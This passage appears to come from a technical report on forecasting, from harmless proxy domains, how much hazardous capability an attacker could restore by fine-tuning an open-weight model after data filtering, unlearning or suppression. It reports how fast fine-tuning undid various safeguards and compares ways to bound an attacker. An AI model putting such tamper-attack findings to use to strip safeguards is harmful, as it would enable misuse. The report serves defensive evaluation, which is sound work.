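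But developers who filter hazardous material are trying to make this premise false. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) measured how far a model's abilities in two neighbouring subjects can diverge, using medicine as a stand-in for a hazardous subject and biology as its harmless neighbour. They pretrained models with 113 million to about 1 billion parameters on educational web pages, after removing the most medical 20% of the text. In some models, they also actively suppressed medicine by following every 50 ordinary training steps with one step that made the model worse at predicting a sample of the removed pages.

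They then measured how much the loss on correct answers to test questions had risen, compared with a model trained on everything. At the largest size, filtering alone raised the loss about three times as much for medicine as for biology, and filtering with suppression about seven times as much. An evaluator who used biology as a proxy for medicine in such a model would badly misjudge how much the model still had to learn.

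Tests before fine-tuning can also miss differences that matter. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) describes an experiment with 14 versions of a small classifier for news articles. Every version gives the same outputs, which contain no information about the right answer. They differ only in a factor s, between 0 and 1, that scales one set of frozen weights.

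The simulated attack then retrains a neighbouring set of weights by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights step by step to reduce the loss. Because the two sets of weights multiply each other, attacking a scaled version has the same effect as attacking the full-scale version with a learning rate s² times as large. At s = 0.01 the effective learning rate is 10,000 times smaller, and at s = 0 the model never learns. An attacker could avoid this slowdown by changing the frozen weights or raising the learning rate. Still, the example shows that models with identical outputs can differ in how much training it takes to restore an ability.

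A developer could try to make premise 3 true. If she filters a harmless subject out of the pretraining data in the same way as the hazardous one, the model should know similarly little about both, and the harmless subject becomes a fairer proxy. The model would then lack some useful knowledge. The two subjects would be less well matched if the filter missed more of one than of the other, since even traces can matter, as Hernandez and colleagues found with Python.

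### Gain against final level

An invented example shows what happens when only premise 3 fails. Suppose the reducible loss on both subjects is proportional to

(D₀ + D)^(−0.2)

where D₀ is what the model already knows, expressed in tokens, and D is the number of new tokens. (Unlike the pre-learned data size, D_l, this D₀ is an actual amount of data.) The evaluator has 100 million new tokens of proxy data, and the attacker has 100 million of target data. The model's knowledge of the proxy is worth 1 billion tokens, but because of a filter its knowledge of the target is worth only 10 million. If the proxy's starting loss is set to 1, the results are:

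| Subject | D₀ (tokens) | Reducible loss before | Reducible loss after | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy | 1 billion | 1.00 | 0.98 | 2% |
| Filtered target | 10 million | 2.51 | 1.55 | 38% |

The attacker's percentage improvement is about 20 times the evaluator's, but the attacker's model still ends with a reducible loss about 1.6 times the proxy's. The proxy therefore understates the attacker's gain and overstates the attacker's final capability. New data helps a model more when it has been trained on little relevant data, but 100 million tokens don't fully make up for what the filter removed. If each model were trained on 10 billion new tokens, their final losses would be within 2% of each other.

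A model that performs poorly at first can improve a lot with little training. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) notes that reducing a loss from 10 to 9 takes much less data and compute than reducing it from 3 to 2.

An inability argument holds only if the model an attacker ends up with can't do the dangerous task, so it depends on that model's final level of performance. The gain matters more for other decisions, such as how closely a government should guard a dataset.

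The evaluator can forecast the final loss on the target in two ways. She can measure the model's starting loss on the target and apply the percentage improvement from the proxy, or she can assume that the final loss will be the same as on the proxy. The table shows both forecasts for the example above and for the reverse case, in which the model starts with a lower loss on the target than on the proxy. This could happen if the proxy were newly written material about an invented organism and the target were on the public web.

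| Reducible loss on the target after fine-tuning | Model knows the proxy better | Model knows the target better |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 1.55 | 0.98 |
| Forecast from the target's start and the proxy's gain | 2.46 | 0.62 |
| Forecast from the proxy's final level | 0.98 | 1.55 |

Each method underestimates the attacker in one case and overestimates him in the other. An evaluator who doesn't know which case applies can use whichever forecast has the lower loss, which never underestimates him if the two curves differ only in D₀. The proxy's final level is the lower forecast when the model knows the proxy better, because the proxy has the larger total, D₀ + D. Applying the proxy's gain gives the lower forecast when the model knows the target better, because the same new data lowers the proxy loss by a larger percentage than the target loss.

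This rule can fail if the target is easier to learn than the proxy. Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that, for some pairs of datasets, the reducible loss on one was 0.55 times that on the other after the same amount of training. Applying that factor to the filtered target would lower its final loss from 1.55 to about 0.85, below the proxy's 0.98.

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) estimates the level by proxy, multiplying a model's willingness to answer dangerous questions by its capability score on benign ones. The paper acknowledges that this may overestimate dangerous capability if the model is worse at the dangerous questions. Such an overestimate errs on the side of caution, as in the filtered case.

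### The attacker's data and skill

Premise 4 (a limit on the attacker's data) is easiest to defend when the hazardous material is a fairly small body of documents. A developer that filters its pretraining data has already searched a large part of the public web for such documents and can count what it found. The evaluator can also state the limit in her claim, for example that nobody with fewer than 10 million tokens could reach the threshold. Readers can then judge whether a particular attacker might have more.

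A count of public documents leaves out private data and text that an attacker could generate with another AI model. Tokens also differ in quality. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which the contents of the fine-tuning dataset strongly affected how well an attack worked. They add that it is unclear how much the need to obtain data would limit attackers. Computing power is unlikely to limit them, since the longest attacks by O'Brien and colleagues took about 17 hours on two graphics processors.

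A wrong limit matters more when the curve is steeper. Suppose the attacker has ten times as much data as the evaluator assumed, and the new data far outweighs what the model already knew. The attacker's reducible loss would then be 37% below the evaluator's forecast with an exponent of 0.2, but only 13% below it with an exponent of 0.06. When the curve is nearly flat, a rough estimate of the attacker's data is enough, provided the curve stays flat.

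OpenAI has given the best defence so far of premise 5, that the attacker trains no better than the evaluator. *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that gpt-oss-120b stayed below OpenAI's High threshold in biology and cybersecurity even after fine-tuning with the company's "field-leading training stack", which few attackers could match. Glarou and Jaggi also addressed the premise, on a smaller scale, by giving the simulated attacker whichever learning rate and schedule undid each model's safeguard with the least data.

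This is still unusual. Casper and colleagues knew of no frontier open-weight model other than gpt-oss whose developer had reported fine-tuning attacks before release. They also note that researchers who build a safeguard often report that it withstands thousands of fine-tuning examples or more, but when other teams attack the same kinds of safeguard, even the best last only several hundred training steps. The two figures are hard to compare directly because each step can use many examples, but outside teams have repeatedly broken safeguards designed to resist tampering.

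The premise also becomes less likely to hold over time, because a developer can't recall open weights and an attacker might use methods invented years after the assessment. Righetti and colleagues report that AI coding agents are already making this kind of fine-tuning accessible to less skilled people.

An evaluator can express part of the difference in skill as an amount of data. The better training methods of Kim and colleagues, for example, had about the same effect as using five times as much data. An evaluator who suspects that an attacker has a similar advantage could read her curve at five times the attacker's likely amount of data. This adjustment wouldn't cover an attacker who gave the model better tools or found a hidden skill that she had missed.

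### From loss to capability

The main defence of premise 6 is that loss has practical advantages. Hernandez and colleagues observe that simple scaling equations are easier to find for loss than for accuracy. Glarou and Jaggi measured the loss on correct answers because the accuracy of small models can stay close to chance. But loss on hazardous documents may not predict success at a hazardous task, just as loss did not predict translation quality in some of the translation experiments.

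Filtering a model's training data can look almost useless by one measure and effective by another. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, the largest filtered model needed only about 100,000 tokens of medical research articles, roughly the length of a novel, to match the unfiltered model's loss on such articles. The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues resisted training on about 150 million distinct tokens of biothreat-related text. The studies used different models and subjects, but much of the difference probably comes from what they measured. O'Brien and colleagues tested factual knowledge, whereas a model can lower its loss on research articles just by picking up their style and vocabulary.

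Two safeguards in the same study can compare differently on the two measures. Glarou and Jaggi's suppressed model needed about nine times as much medical text as a token-filtered model to match the unfiltered model's loss on research articles. When they continued the attack well past that point, the two models scored about the same on medical questions.

An evaluator can avoid some of these problems by measuring task scores directly instead of converting from loss, but she then has to defend her choice of test. Epoch AI, in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, judged that the Virology Capabilities Test reveals much more about real-world biological risk than WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge. This is partly because the virology test covers practical know-how that is rarely written down. O'Brien and colleagues used the biology part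 of WMDP, so even a perfect forecast of its scores would be weak evidence of what an attacker could do in a laboratory.

### Three uses of a proxy result

How much each of the six premises matters depends on the evaluator's purpose. An evaluator might want to estimate the attacker's final capability, put an upper limit on it, or only find out which of several models or safeguards would be safest.

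| Premise | Point estimate | Upper bound from an easier proxy | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Shared form | Needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| 2. Exponents and floors | Needed | The target must not overtake the proxy | The order must stay the same as data grows |
| 3. Starting knowledge | Needed | The model must know the proxy at least as well | Any mismatch must be similar for every model |
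| 4. Attacker's data | Needed | Needed | A rough range is enough |
| 5. Attacker's skill | Needed | Needed | Extra skill must not help much more against one model than another |
| 6. Loss to capability | Needed | Needed only if she measures loss | Lower loss must mean greater capability |

#### Point estimates

A point estimate depends on every premise and needs a number for each, so the errors compound. If five of the premises each introduce an independent factor-of-two error in the attacker's equivalent amount of data, the typical combined error is a factor of about 5. If all five errors are in the same direction, the combined error is a factor of 32. They may well be, because a single filter can change both the starting knowledge and the exponent. Current evidence doesn't support a point estimate for any hazardous domain.

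#### Upper bounds

An upper bound is more promising. The evaluator chooses a proxy that is easier than the target, such as a harmless subject with clearer explanations and more worked examples. If the model stays below the danger threshold on this subject after plenty of fine-tuning, it should stay below it on the harder one. She needs to know only that the model would score no higher on the target than on the proxy at any amount of data the attacker might have, not the shape of the target's curve. Her experiment has to use at least as much data as the attacker might have, or she is extrapolating again.

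This works for the final level but not for the gain. In the invented example, the proxy was easier because the model already knew it well, so the model improved on it by only 2%. An evaluator who treated that 2% as the most an attacker could gain would be wrong by a factor of about 20.

It is also hard to be sure that the proxy is easier. Experts judge how hard a subject is for people, which may differ from how hard it is for a model. A higher starting score on the proxy isn't enough evidence either. Lin and colleagues found that models that did worse at first sometimes overtook others after fine-tuning, and a model's scores on two subjects could switch order in the same way.

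The bound may also be too high to be useful. A strong model will do well on any easy proxy, but that doesn't show whether it could do the harder task. Wallace and colleagues obtained a useful result partly because gpt-oss still struggled with long practice exercises in hacking. Upper bounds may therefore stop being useful to developers as their models improve.

#### Rankings

Rankings need the least. As Magnusson and colleagues found with pretraining datasets, it is easier to tell which of two is better than to tell by how much. Glarou and Jaggi provide a similar test for safeguards. They measured how many million tokens of medical articles it took to bring each protected model to the unfiltered model's loss:

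| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering and unlearning | Document filtering and suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

Suppression ranked first and document filtering last at every size, while token filtering and unlearning swapped places between the two smallest models. Suppression's advantage was much less stable than its rank. Suppression needed 3 times as much text as document filtering at 113 million parameters and 20 times as much at about 1 billion, even though Glarou and Jaggi used a weaker setting for the largest model. A pilot study on the smallest models would have correctly ranked suppression first but badly underestimated its advantage.

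The order also depends on whether the evaluator tests before or after fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, the two largest unlearned models did worse on medical questions than the suppressed ones, so unlearning looked like the strongest protection. But at the largest size, fine-tuning undid unlearning with less than a tenth as much text.

The inference also assumes that a ranking measured on medicine holds for a hazardous subject. Casper and colleagues conclude from the existing studies that filtering lasts better when it covers an entire field of science or engineering than when it covers a niche topic. Medicine is a very broad field, so filtering might perform worse relative to the alternatives on a narrow hazardous subject than it does on medicine.

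Rankings can support a decision to release a model, but only by showing how it compares with other models. OpenAI compared gpt-oss-120b with other open models and found that on most biology evaluations at least one of them already scored about as well. It concluded that the release was unlikely to significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models. That conclusion could be true whether all the models are safe or all are dangerous, so it can't replace an inability argument.

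### A back-test on harmless domains

Forecasters often test a method on past cases whose outcomes they know but keep hidden from the method. An evaluator could test the whole inference in this way by treating harmless domains as if they were hazardous:

1. Choose perhaps 20 harmless domains that vary in the ways that matter. Some should consist of many separate facts and others of regular patterns, and some should be common in the pretraining data and others rare or filtered out.
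2. Fine-tune the same model on each domain, using several amounts of data up to the largest amount an attacker might have. Measure both loss and task scores.
3. Hide one domain's results. Choose a proxy for it by the rule that she would use in a real assessment, and forecast the hidden curve from the proxy and the other domains. Use only information that would be available for a hazardous domain, such as the starting score.
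4. Compare the forecast with the hidden results, then repeat with each of the other domains hidden in turn.
5. Report every error, including its direction, and not just the average.

The forecasting formula and the rule for choosing proxies have to stay fixed throughout the test. If the evaluator adjusts either one after seeing the forecast errors, the test will overstate how well they work.

The closest precedent is the test that Que and colleagues ran on harmless domains left out of their fit. But they needed the left-out domain's loss from early in training, which a misuse evaluator would not have. They also reported only the average over all the ways of dividing the domains, so readers can't tell how bad the worst predictions were, and those matter most for an inability argument.

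Suppose an evaluator runs the back-test on nine domains and divides the true final reducible loss in each by her forecast. She gets 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3, 1.5 and 1.9. A ratio below 1 is dangerous because it means the model learned more than she predicted. To be cautious, she multiplies her forecast for the hazardous domain by 0.6, the lowest ratio, so a forecast of 0.50 becomes 0.30.

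If the hazardous domain is like a tenth draw from the same set, it has about one chance in ten of being worse than all nine. With n domains, the chance is about 1/(n + 1), so the evaluator would need about 19 domains to bring it down to 5% and 99 for 1%. Using many proxies for each hidden domain doesn't help much, because twenty domains give 380 ordered pairs of proxy and target but still only 20 separate targets.

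The same experiment could test upper bounds more simply. For each hidden domain, experts would pick a proxy they expected to be easier, and the evaluator would record how often the hidden domain ended with a higher score than its proxy. If this never happened in 30 independent trials, she could be about 95% confident that the bound fails less than 10% of the time.

Fine-tuning on 20 domains would be fairly cheap. Filtering is expensive because a model has to be pretrained without each filtered domain. A developer could save money by removing several harmless subjects in a single pretraining run, although removing one subject might also weaken the model's knowledge of the others.

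### Whether a hazardous domain is one more draw

The 1/(n + 1) rule assumes that the hazardous domain is exchangeable with the harmless ones, meaning that nothing known in advance makes its error likely to be larger or smaller than theirs. This is somewhat plausible, because a model learns to predict dangerous text by the same process as any other text, and a subject is dangerous because of what people can do with it. A dangerous protocol and a harmless one might therefore be equally hard to learn.

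But hazardous domains also differ from harmless ones in ways that affect learning curves. Governments classify some of the material, developers filter some out of training data, and experts may not publish the most important details. Researchers choose harmless domains for a back-test because plenty of data is available, so those domains would tend to differ from the target in data availability. Developers also train models to refuse hazardous requests, which can hide what a model knows about the hazardous domain but not what it knows about the harmless ones.

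Attackers look for the subject, dataset and model that would give them the most. An attacker who tries five hazardous domains needs only one of them to work. If the evaluator's margin has a 5% chance of being too small for each domain, and the errors are independent, the chance that it is too small for at least one of the five is about 23%.

The evaluator can reduce the problem by building a set of harmless domains that resemble the hazardous one. She could match them on how much text the filter removed, how well the model scores at first, and how much the subject depends on separate facts. The virus experiments suggest that this last feature matters a lot, since a DNA model quickly learned from close relatives to predict species it had never seen. But she can match only on features she can observe, and she can't fully observe a secret domain.

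For this reason, she should treat the spread of errors in a back-test as a minimum. If a method makes large errors on harmless domains, she has no reason to trust it on a hazardous one. If the errors are small, their spread is a reasonable starting point for a margin, but she should make the margin wider than the back-test suggests.

With a small, controlled sample of target data, she could also measure how the model responds to the first few examples and compare this with its response in the harmless domains. If the hazardous domain falls outside the range of the harmless ones, she can't use the back-test to set a margin.
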